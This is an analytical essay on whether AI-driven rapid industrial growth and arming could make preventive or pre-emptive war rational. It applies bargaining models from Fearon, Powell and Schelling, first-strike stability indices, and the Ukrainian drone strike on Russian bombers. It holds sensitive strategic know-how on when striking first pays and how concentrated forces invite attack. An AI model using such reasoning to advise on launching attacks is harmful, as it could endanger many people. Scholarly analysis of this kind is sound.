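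Davidson then considers two objections. The first is that countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest unless its share rose above half. Davidson thinks such a rise is plausible, because a gain like Britain's in the Industrial Revolution would take the American share to about 70 per cent, and the United States and its allies together already exceed half. The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. A leader might, however, accept a temporary fall in output to gain lasting dominance.

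Davidson takes copying more seriously. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services to foreign manufacturers. Robot factories would then be built abroad as well. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading.

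A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version expects secrets to leak less once AI systems have replaced the human researchers who know them. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of some years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. That is a big assumption, because frightened rivals would be considering those measures. Davidson also leaves out military intervention.

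Other countries would have some time to consider their response. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed constant. It would match the rest of the world combined after 19 months and reach 99 per cent of world output after a little over eight years.

A dangerous military lead could come much sooner. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why reaching twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure is presumably 30 years because economies have recently taken about that long to double, partly through better technology. But an economy that doubled by copying its existing factories would have twice as many of the same weapons, which would help in a war far less than having weapons 30 years more advanced.

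### Energy, materials and construction

Energy is the hardest of these limits to overcome. It is already a large part of the economy, and new power plants require a lot of capital. Fossil fuels allow the fastest growth for a while, but Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil. With solar power and four hours of battery storage, the doubling time rises from under 11 months to about 18. Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, so 18 months is probably optimistic for an economy that relied on solar alone.

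Better technology could change this a great deal. The fourth part of Binder's series sketches a lightweight solar power system designed to last one year instead of twenty-five. The system and the factories that make it could double in between ten days and a month. It would need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder thinks robots and chips, which have long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy would.

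Ores should last for several doublings. As the better deposits run out, copper mines would need two to three times as much capital per tonne, but mining is such a small part of the economy that overall growth would barely slow. A particular state may still run short of some minerals. Dysprosium, used in the magnets of high-performance motors, comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Binder's model of the changeover assumes that existing American trade continues as before, which would not hold in an arms race with a main supplier.

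Averages can also hide a shortage of one component. Another reader thought advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, because their makers need very complex equipment with long lead times. Binder was sceptical but accepted that the model could miss such a problem inside a broader industry. Denain and Rivière identify the precision gears in the joints as the scarcest part of humanoid robots. Today's entire supply of these gears would be enough for roughly 500,000 robots a year, which is 30 times current robot production but a tiny fraction of the number of manual workers in the world.

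Construction sets a different kind of limit. Denain and Rivière think a well-funded factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. A long wait does not rule out fast growth, because a state can start several factories or mines at once, but it does tie up machines that could have been producing. If capital would grow at a rate *r* with no delay, and new capital takes a time *L* to come into service, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

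*g* = *r*e^(−*gL*)

If an economy would double every 4.2 months with no construction delay, a six-month delay would lengthen its doubling time to 7.3 months. Making its machines twice as productive would halve the doubling time without the delay, but with it would only cut the time from 7.3 months to 4.9. Past a certain point, a state gains more from building faster than from better machines, and China starts well ahead in building speed.

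### Turning industrial growth into weapons

Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. That seems right in the long run, but in the first few years a state could gain more by converting existing factories to weapons production than by building new ones. If a government raised weapons from 1 per cent of the country's output to 16 per cent, weapons production would grow sixteenfold without any economic growth. Weapons also need large quantities of machinery and metals, the industries that expand first in Binder's model of the changeover, doubling within months.

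Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting an American car plant for a new product takes six to ten months. New weapons may take longer, since they need explosives, testing and trained units as well as an assembly line.

A state must also decide when to stop building factories and start building weapons. Binder's model implies that a planner who wants the most of some product at a distant date should first expand the fastest-growing industries and switch to the product only near the end. Suppose a state's industry doubles each year when it builds only factories and does not grow when it builds only weapons. Over four years, a state that builds weapons from the start makes four years' worth at today's capacity, while one that builds factories for three years and weapons in the fourth makes eight years' worth.

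After two years, however, the patient state has no new weapons, while its rival has two years' worth. The patient state can also switch too late. If conversion takes eight months, it has only four months left for production and ends up with 2.7 years' worth of weapons, compared with 3.3 for the rival that began converting at once. It would have had 5.3 if it had switched after two years.

These choices could easily mislead an observer, because a government preparing for a war four years away would spend the first two years building the same factories as one that wanted only to get rich.

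Weapons can also go out of date before a war comes. Binder assumes that technology doesn't change, so machines wear out but never become obsolete. In an arms race where both sides use AI, designs might improve every few months. If a force had been doubling every year for some time, only 29 per cent of its weapons would be less than six months old. With a doubling time of three months, the share would be 75 per cent, so faster growth partly offsets obsolescence. With yearly doubling, a state that started six months late could still match the leader if each of its newer weapons was worth 1.4 of the leader's.

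## When does an expected shift in power make war look rational?

A rival's growing arsenal may worry a government, but it doesn't by itself make war the better choice. War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee how a war between them would end would both do better to agree on roughly that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) worked out when such an agreement exists and why rational leaders might still fail to reach it. One reason is the commitment problem, which makes the speed of a shift in power matter as well as its size.

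### Why a peaceful settlement should exist

In Fearon's simplest example, two states have $100 to divide. War would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so it is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives each state more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

More generally, suppose one state would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost that state *a* and its opponent *b*, measured as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace whenever the first state's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. A change in the balance of power moves this range but does not eliminate it. A state whose chance of winning had dropped from 60 to 30 per cent would have to accept a smaller share, but it would still do better by settling than by fighting.

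Secrets can keep two states from finding a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose they are dividing $100 and war would cost each of them $20. If each privately expects certain victory, each values war at $80, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. They could in principle share what they know, but a state that reveals its strengths may lose them. In 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia about how their forces compared, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it. Fast arming would probably create more disagreements of this kind, because the weapons would be new and untested in battle.

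War can also break out when neither side has any secrets, because nothing can hold a rising state to a deal once it has grown stronger. In the model, this risk depends directly on how fast states can arm.

### Why a rising state cannot buy off a declining one

Suppose the disputed prize yields benefits worth 1 every year, and leaders give each year δ times the weight of the year before. With δ = 0.9, the prize is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 in total. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and a war next year with probability *p* − Δ. By fighting, it would lose value equal to a share *c* of the prize.

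If it fights now, it can expect

(*p* − *c*)/(1 − δ)

If it waits, the rising state can hand over everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, though, the rising state will offer only as much as its weakened rival could get by fighting then. At best, peace is worth

1 + δ(*p* − Δ − *c*)/(1 − δ)

War is worth more when

δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 + *c* − *p*)

This is Fearon's condition for preventive war, with the cost of war expressed as a share of the prize. The rising state would give up more to avoid being attacked, but it can hand over only one year's benefits at a time. It can only promise the rest, and by next year it will be strong enough to break its promises.

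With δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, the threshold for Δ is about 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points a year. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall by 30 points. If that takes two years, it loses 15 points in the first year. War now is worth 4, while the best available peace is worth 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so the state attacks. If the same fall takes ten years, it loses 3 points in the first year, and peace can be worth as much as 4.33, which is more than war. Measuring time in half-years instead of years barely changes the threshold, which becomes 6.5 points a year.

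The slow decline stays peaceful only if the rising state gives up about two-thirds of the prize in the first year, although its rival would have only a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. A government that knows it will soon be stronger may find this concession hard to explain at home.

Fearon stresses that the declining state here fears the peace it will have to accept later. It may choose war even if it expects no attack, and even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other's motives. If the rising state could bind itself to give up 45 per cent of the prize every year, the declining state would receive 4.5 instead of the 4 it expects from war. The rising state would keep 5.5 instead of the 2 it would get from war if it too bore a cost of 0.2.

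Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make such a promise believable if it alone had very powerful AI. A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is larger than the gain from breaking it, and the gain from dominating every rival could be enormous. An aggressive government could therefore keep the promise until it was strong enough to break it. A financial guarantee that looks serious today might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. Officials are also replaced, and their aims can change once domination is within reach. Fearon's model assumes that motives are known and fixed, so the real problem may be harder than the one he describes.

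### How sensitive is the threshold?

The numbers in the example are invented, and the result moves a lot when they change.

| Change to the example | Smallest yearly fall in the chance of winning that makes war pay |
|---|---|
| None (δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.2) | 6.7 points |
| More patient leaders (δ = 0.97) | 1.9 points |
| Less patient leaders (δ = 0.8) | 15 points |
| Stronger declining state (*p* = 0.9) | 3.3 points |
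| Costlier war (*c* = 0.4) | 8.9 points |
| Very costly war (*c* = 0.5 or more) | No fall is large enough |

Patience usually helps states cooperate, but it makes war more likely when a state expects to lose power, because patient leaders care more about the many years in which their state will be weak. Current strength also makes war more likely, because a state that would probably win today has the most to lose by waiting.

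The last row follows from a limit on how bad peace can get. Even a state that expects to end up with nothing can receive the whole prize this year, which is worth 1, so attacking is rational only if war is worth more than 1. That requires *p* − *c* to exceed 1 − δ. If the declining state's expected losses from war exceed its expected gains (*c* greater than *p*), no shift in power makes attacking worthwhile, however large or sudden. A general nuclear war would presumably do more damage than almost any prize is worth.

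The threshold also depends on who does well in the later bargaining. Fearon's version lets the rising state make all the demands, so that after the shift it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition. Add up what each state could secure by fighting now, and subtract the sum from the total value of the prize. The remainder is the surplus that peace preserves. War follows when the value of fighting to the rising state, with next year's value discounted, grows by more than that surplus in a single period:

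δ*M*ᵣ(next) − *M*ᵣ(now) > *B* − [*M*ᵣ(now) + *M*ₔ(now)]

*B* is the total value of the prize, and *M*ᵣ and *M*ₔ are what the rising and declining states could secure by force. In the example, *B* is 10, and the declining state could secure 4 and the rising state 2, leaving a surplus of 4. The declining state's chance of winning would have to fall by about 47 percentage points in one year to satisfy Powell's condition.

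The gap between 6.7 and 47 points is so wide because Powell's condition guarantees war even if the declining state could expect to keep the entire surplus afterwards. Real bargaining probably falls between the two versions. A fall of 30 points over two years is therefore dangerous if the declining state expects harsh treatment, but need not lead to war if it expects to keep getting good terms. In both versions, spreading the same shift over a longer time makes peace easier to keep.

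Powell shows that the same mechanism covers first-strike advantages, because a state that decides to keep talking lets its opponent have the first shot.

### From doubling times to reasons for war

We can apply this model to the example of automated production, in which one of two equally armed states started doubling its output six months before the other. We assume, crudely, that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined forces.

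If output doubles every three months, a state that starts six months late sees its chance of winning fall from 50 to 31 per cent in the first year. That 19-point fall is far above the threshold for attacking, which is 7.8 points for a state starting at 50 per cent, with the same patience and cost of war as before. If output doubles once a year, the late starter's chance falls by only about 3 points in the first year and 3 more in the second, so it has no reason to attack.

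A seemingly small difference in doubling time can determine whether a short delay is frightening. Estimates of the doubling time for automated industry range from several months to several years, so a short delay might or might not be frightening.

This calculation treats the late starter's decline as permanent, although shared limits on growth could bring the two states level again. Patell and Guest point out that a government might tolerate a rival's dominance for a while if it expected to catch up. The late starter would still have to survive until then on whatever terms the leader set. As it caught up, the leader would become the declining state.

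### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell also describes a path to war that doesn't require a shift in power. Most bargaining models include the cost of fighting but not the cost of maintaining armies. If two states must stay heavily armed indefinitely to deter each other, one may decide that a single war followed by disarmament would be cheaper.

In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could maintain a deterrent against the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the United States would have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment.

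In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war once their combined burden of arms exceeds the share of resources that war would destroy. If together they spent 20 per cent of their resources on arms and a war would permanently destroy 15 per cent, at least one would prefer war. AI could lower the burden of arms by making an adequate defence cheap, or raise it by forcing both states to replace their weapons every few months. The argument assumes that victory removes the threat, which few governments could count on in a world with several great powers.

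### Hidden build-ups

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop the earlier assumption that both states know exactly how fast power will shift. They observe that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments a government chooses to make, rather than from economic growth beyond anyone's control. If everyone can see the investment, their model predicts peace, because the threat of a preventive war deters the government from making it. If the government can hide the investment, it may be tempted to build first and present its rival with the finished force. The rival knows this and may attack without firm evidence that anything is being built.

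In the worked example, even a modest suspicion might be enough to make war rational. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival may be secretly preparing a force that would cut its own chance of winning by 30 percentage points next year. If honest and dishonest rivals make the same offers, the declining state has to act on the expected shift, which is the probability of the build-up multiplied by its size. War becomes rational once that probability passes 22 per cent, because the expected shift (0.22 × 0.3) then reaches the threshold of about 0.067. At a suspicion just above that level, nearly four in five such attacks would hit a state that was not preparing a force.

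Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that better software for existing weapons should be more likely to lead to war than new factories that shift power by the same amount, because a rival can't detect the software improvements and so can't deter them.

Doubt can also keep a government from going to war. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might be unsure about: whether AI can deliver decisive superiority at all, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the declining state would be left with nothing from next year if all three were true. War would be rational only if the chance of all three being true exceeded one in six. If each had an independent, even chance of being true, the combined chance would be one in eight, so the state would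 wait.

This reassurance is weaker than it looks. The state in the example can lose only the disputed prize. A government that fears for its existence may put the loss much higher and act on a smaller chance of it. The doubts also may not be independent, since one breakthrough could settle both the first and the second. Even so, a plain promise that made the third danger look somewhat less likely could keep an adversary below its threshold, even if the promise did not fully convince it.

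In her chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that ambiguity is the main danger, because the risk of miscalculation comes largely from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. The bargaining model supports her on openness, but it supports her on speed only if the faster race does not also shift military power faster. In the same collection, Miles Brundage sees speed itself as the hazard, mainly because competitors cut corners on safety.

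### Objections

One objection, which Fearon accepts, is that states can bargain over the build-up as well as over the issue in dispute. A rising state may have good reason to limit its new strength, or to transfer some of it, if that prevents an attack. European powers once practised "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. A modern equivalent might be a limit on weapons factories, or an agreement that the leader share its technology.

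How well a deal over sources of power can prevent war depends on what the deal covers. Powell discusses bargaining over sources of power such as a mountain pass. If each small concession shifts the balance only slightly, the states can keep adjusting and never need to fight. If one concession causes a jump in power, the state asked to make it may prefer war. States can transfer or close factories one at a time. Sharing an AI system that designs better weapons may cause a jump, as giving up a mountain pass can, because a copy could give the recipient most of the benefit at once. Limiting industrial growth has a different drawback, because the rising state would give up wealth as well as arms.

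Governments may also be unable to foresee the shift. In the model, leaders compare a fall of 3 points in their odds of victory with one of 15, but no intelligence service can measure those odds that finely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of work on the AGI race, says that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is still vague.

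Erik Gartzke goes further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in fighting is close to random. If he is right, the thresholds above cannot predict when a war will start, though they can still show which changes make a crisis more dangerous. They were calculated from invented numbers, so they could do no more than that even if he is wrong.

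The most practical objection is that an attack may not stop the shift. The same RAND essay argues against proposals to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, on the grounds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a successful attack might only delay the shift. In the example, preventing a 30-point fall permanently is worth 2.7 years of the prize, but delaying it by two years is worth only about 0.5 years, and the attacker would still bear the burden of the attack and its aftermath.

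That objection is weaker in a close race. A state six months behind would need to delay the leader by only six months to draw level. If it used that time to get ahead, its attack would do more than postpone its decline. But the leader would have strong reason to retaliate in kind, so the attacker could not count on keeping those six months.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that leaders may fight a war that leaves their country worse off if victory would help them stay in power, because their domestic rivals cannot commit to looking after them once they leave office.

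### Preventive attack in a race for AGI

Burdette and Demelash (2025) give the fullest application of these ideas to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They assume rapid progress towards AGI and ask how it would affect international politics. RAND published a version of the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which Clark (2025) quotes at length in issue 430 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*.

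Their framework has four variables, and three of them have close counterparts in the bargaining model:

| Variable | Counterpart in the bargaining model |
|---|---|
| What kind of shift in power leaders expect | The size and speed of the fall, Δ |
| How well different preventive strategies would work | The chance that an attack stops the shift, and for how long |
| What those strategies would cost | *c*, including the risk of a wider war |
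| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable | None: the model assumes that the stronger state will press its advantage |

The fourth variable, how much a state fears a stronger rival, matters more than its absence from the model suggests. The state may fear excessive demands as well as war. Britain did not consider a preventive war against the United States as American industry pulled further ahead after 1945, most likely because it did not expect American strength to harm it. Two allies can therefore respond quite differently from two enemies to the same shift in power.

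Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think war is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Slow adoption would reduce the danger, because a state that is behind would think it had time to catch up. Spreading out data centres, protecting them and building spares would also help, because an attack would then achieve less.

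They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. One possible explanation from the bargaining model is that a state with a monopoly would be very strong for the moment but would expect to decline as others caught up. If its chance of winning were 90 per cent, a fall of only 3.3 percentage points a year would make war rational, compared with 7.8 points for a state with an even chance. The monopolist might also expect war to do it less harm, because its own AI could help defend it. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast and attack an opponent about as strong as itself.

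These findings are judgements reached by applying a framework to scenarios, not observed frequencies, and other writers who use much the same theory disagree about the odds. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low end of a wide range of estimates. Much of the disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on an attack if they expected AGI to leave them permanently at the mercy of an enemy set on destroying them, and thought they could use force without setting off a general war. Leaders would have to hold all of these beliefs at once, which is a good reason to put the probability low.

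In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon, writing thirty years after his original article, argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, so even a state with a huge economic and conventional lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the model, *c* stays very high, and the weaker state has much less to fear from the shift. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a government could still attack because it believed its rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no such power was technically possible.

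## When does it pay to strike first in a crisis?

A state that has no reason to fear long-term decline may still attack if it thinks its rival is about to. Whether it gains by striking first depends on how likely the rival's attack is and how much worse it would be to go second. A quickly built force can make going second more or less dangerous, depending on how the weapons are deployed. Thousands of scattered weapons are hard to destroy in one strike, but the same weapons crowded into a few depots make a tempting target.

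### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling worked out the logic of striking first for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and again in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, so either may fire in what he believes is self-defence.

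Two states in a crisis can face the same problem. Suppose one of them would suffer these losses:

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | 100 |
| State strikes | 40 | 70 |

The state does best if nobody attacks. If *q* is the chance that the rival will strike, the state loses 100*q* on average by holding back and 70*q* + 40(1 − *q*) by striking. Striking is better once *q* exceeds 40/70, or 57 per cent.

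A state loses 40 if it attacks a rival that would have held back. If it holds back and the rival attacks, it loses 100, which is 30 more than the 70 it would have lost by attacking. The state should therefore attack when the odds of being attacked, *q*/(1 − *q*), exceed 40/30.

Suppose new weapons let the state destroy more of its rival's force at the outset. It loses 10 instead of 40 if it alone strikes, and 55 instead of 70 if both do. The two mistakes now add losses of 10 and 45, so the threshold falls to 10/55, or 18 per cent. War is more likely because it is now less destructive for the side that starts it. Most of the fall in the threshold comes from the smaller loss when the state alone strikes. That change by itself would lower the threshold to 25 per cent, while the smaller loss when both strike would by itself lower it only to 47 per cent.

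Protecting forces has the opposite effect. If the state sheltered its forces well enough to reduce its loss from going second from 100 to 60, the threshold for striking first would rise from 18 to 67 per cent.

### Do the fears multiply?

Schelling asked whether small suspicions could grow as each side worried about the other's worries. He found that they do not grow if both governments calculate coolly and know the basic risk, which is the chance that the other side will attack through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war.

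Suppose this risk is 20 per cent on each side. With the old weapons, a state expects to lose 20 on average if it holds back and 46 if it strikes, so it waits. Its rival can work this out and so fears only the basic risk. With the new weapons, the state still expects to lose 20 if it holds back, but only 19 if it strikes. Both states now attack, and the danger jumps directly from the basic risk to certainty. Powell later argued, as Fearon notes, that rational adversaries do not fall into a spiral of fear.

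A crew operating a warning radar may mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For a given budget, a government can make one error less likely only by making the other more likely. A frightened government will act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival then has reason to act on weaker evidence too.

Suppose each state's chance of attacking by mistake is 5 per cent plus half of its rival's chance. Both chances then settle at 10 per cent. If the fraction rises from half to three-quarters, both settle at 20 per cent, above the 18 per cent threshold at which a deliberate attack also becomes rational. Newly fielded weapons would probably make false alarms more common for a time, because analysts would not yet know what a routine exercise with them looked like.

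Schelling also concluded that a state may gain by visibly weakening its own ability to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### When no settlement can hold

In Schelling's example, a householder would rather let a burglar leave than shoot him. Fearon considers a harsher case, in which two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Both prefer peace to a gunfight, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the other for breaking the peace.

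For states, let *f* be the first state's chance of winning if it strikes first and *s* its chance if it strikes second, with *a* and *b* again the two sides' costs of war. The first state will attack unless its peacetime share is at least *f* − *a*. Its opponent will attack if that share is more than *s* + *b*. A settlement therefore exists only if

*f* − *s* ≤ *a* + *b*

Two states can divide a disputed prize peacefully only if striking first raises a state's chance of victory by no more than their combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. Suppose war would cost each side 20 per cent of the prize. If each state wins 60 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 40 per cent when it strikes second, neither gains by attacking as long as both get at least 40 per cent of the prize. If those chances are 75 and 25 per cent, each state needs at least 55 per cent, so any division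 leaves at least one side better off attacking.

Quickly built unmanned forces might affect both sides of the condition by making surprise more effective and by lowering the cost of war, since fewer soldiers would be at risk. If they halved each side's cost of war in the 60–40 example, only an exactly even split would keep the peace.

Fearon doubts that real wars happen because first-strike advantages rule out every possible settlement. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not reason that war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats agreed. They had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks first-strike advantages make war more likely by narrowing the range of settlements, so that a dispute that is hard to divide, or a few signals of resolve, can lead to war. The 1914 example would be less reassuring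 if a state had acquired its new weapons only weeks before the crisis, because states would have had little experience of living at peace with them.

### Measuring the temptation

Glenn Kent and David Thaler of RAND developed a way to compare whole nuclear arsenals. Their report *First-Strike Stability* (1989) defines first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. Analysts simulate a nuclear exchange twice, once with a state going first and once with the same state going second. A later technical note, *Optimization of stability index versus first strike cost*, defines the stability index as the cost of the first strike divided by the cost of the second.

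A state with an index near 1 gains little by striking first. In the example above, the index is 40/100, or 0.4, with the old weapons and 10/100, or 0.1, with the new ones. For two identical states, multiplying their indices gives a combined index of 0.16 with the old weapons and 0.01 with the new ones.

The index is a ratio, so losses of 4 and 10 give the same 0.4 as losses of 40 and 100, although the second war is ten times worse. It also leaves out how likely the rival is to attack, so it cannot show on its own whether a state should strike.

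Models of first-strike stability are still useful for comparing forces. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found no undue instability between the American and Soviet arsenals of the time. They warned that cutting the number of weapons might by itself reduce stability, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode stability, though a limited defence against accidental launches or smaller powers might not. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by an enemy that had already lost most of its missiles. A state that could mass-produce interceptors would therefore worry its rival more by defending its cities than by defending its missile bases.

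### Numbers, concentration and reloads

Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, shows why basing matters. In the 1960s he had to work out how many warheads to put on each Minuteman missile. By his rule of thumb, a missile with four warheads cost twice as much as a missile with one, and a missile with nine cost three times as much. Larger missiles were cheaper per warhead, but they let the enemy destroy the same number of warheads by hitting fewer targets.

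If an attacker aims *n* warheads at each silo, and each warhead has a chance *k* of destroying its target, the share of silos that survives is (1 − *k*)^*n*. The table applies Kent's formula and his cost rule to a force of 1,650 warheads attacked by 800 warheads, each of which has a 50% chance of destroying its target.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles | Cost (one single-warhead missile = 1) | Warheads surviving |
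|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 | 1,650 | About 1,180 |
| 3 | 550 | About 950 | About 600 |
| 10 | 165 | About 520 | About 60 |

The force in the middle row is close to the one the United States was planning. The force in the last row costs two-thirds less but loses almost all its ability to retaliate.

A state arming in a hurry could easily end up in a position like the one in the last row. Its factories may produce weapons faster than it can build shelters or train scattered units to use them, so new weapons would pile up in a few depots. A rival might then see a brief chance to destroy a large force easily. The owner would know this too, and might prefer to use the weapons rather than lose them.

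Once weapons are dispersed, large numbers offer protection against a first strike. Schelling observed that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the state starts with 200, its enemy needs 200 missiles to reduce them to 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs 800, and if it starts with 800, the enemy needs 2,400.

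By the same arithmetic, a lead in fast arming is less frightening when the other side's weapons are scattered. In the earlier example of two states doubling output every three months, the leader had 146,300 weapons after 18 months and the late starter had 45,500. Suppose the leader knew where all of the late starter's weapons were and fired everything at them, with an even chance of destroying one per shot. About 4,900 would survive, almost as many as the 5,000 that would have survived an all-out attack at the start, when each side had 10,000. But if the late starter kept its weapons in 500 depots, the leader could fire nearly 300 shots at each depot, and few if any weapons would survive.

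An attacker also uses up its own weapons, which makes striking first a bad choice between equal forces of one-way drones. Each drone destroys itself when it hits, so a state that sent 10,000 of them against 10,000 scattered drones, again with even odds of destroying each one, would have none left while its victim still had 5,000.

Reloadable launchers increase the benefit of an early attack. If a launcher can fire twenty missiles in turn, destroying it before it fires prevents all twenty shots. But reserves and factories far from the front reduce the benefit of striking first. A state that makes 5,000 weapons a month can replace a loss of 10,000 in two months, so a surprise attack on its weapons alone would have little lasting effect. The attacker would also have to hit the factories, which would make it much harder to keep the first strike limited.

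### Forces mixed together at sea and in space

The advantage of striking first changes when weapons can fire repeatedly and sit close to their targets. Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that a build-up by two equally advanced powers would fill the oceans and near-Earth orbit with small opposing weapons. No border separates forces there. As the number of weapons grew, each would be closer to its nearest enemy, and a strike would take less time.

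The side that attacked everywhere at once would gain an advantage even over a force programmed to hit back automatically, because news of the attack can travel no faster than light and the victim's machines need time to process and relay it. Gubrud thought the problem was worst in orbit, where weapons might use beams moving at or near the speed of light. Along land borders, strike times would become very short but would not keep falling as the number of weapons grew. He also suggested that a commander might think a war could be confined to these contested zones, away from cities, and so underestimate the danger of attacking.

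In a volume of sea or space, the typical gap between neighbouring weapons falls with the cube root of their number, so a thousandfold build-up brings them only ten times closer. A build-up that large would probably need Gubrud's self-copying machines, but two navies would create a small version of the same problem with present technology if they sent a few hundred drones to shadow each other's ships.

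Gubrud conceded that forces far out in space could be beyond the reach of any practical first strike. For the foreseeable future, states would have to make first strikes impractical by keeping their forces far apart on Earth. Drones with a range of 50 kilometres, kept 200 kilometres behind a border, could not take part in a surprise attack until somebody moved them forward, which would give warning.

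### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Fearon pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) that nuclear weapons favour the defence when a state can retaliate after an attack, but can reward the attacker when they are carried by bombers crowded onto exposed airfields. Ukraine showed how cheaply an attacker could now exploit such basing when it attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. It launched 117 drones from containers close to the targets, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025). Ukraine's security service said the drones combined AI algorithms with control by human operators, according to TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*.

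Ukraine said Operation Spiderweb had damaged or destroyed 41 Russian aircraft. *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (bne IntelliNews, 2025) reports that American officials estimated about 20 were hit, of which 10 or 11 were destroyed. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) also gives 11 strategic bombers destroyed. The Insider judged that the attack had put 12 to 14 out of service, at least temporarily, which is up to 15 per cent of the known fleet.

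In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine destroyed about one strategic bomber for every eleven drones, an excellent exchange for the attacker. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) calls the use of cheap drones against distant targets a blueprint for modern warfare. That is fair for aircraft parked in the open, but much less clear for missiles in silos or submarines at sea, which the attack did not test.

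The operation was also far from a disarming strike, since at least 85 per cent of the bombers remained in service. One of the five attacks failed completely because the munitions exploded on the way to the Ukrainka base, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). The two countries had been at war for years, so Ukraine did not have to weigh the risk of starting one. A government planning a similar first strike in peacetime would need nearly every part of it to work. It would also have to guess the results in advance, and even after Ukraine's operation, estimates of the number of aircraft hit differed by a factor of two.

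### How often do states pre-empt?

Pre-emptive wars are rare. In 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in the preceding century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. A Carnegie Council article that cites this count says such wars are rare because it is hard to interpret an enemy's preparations.

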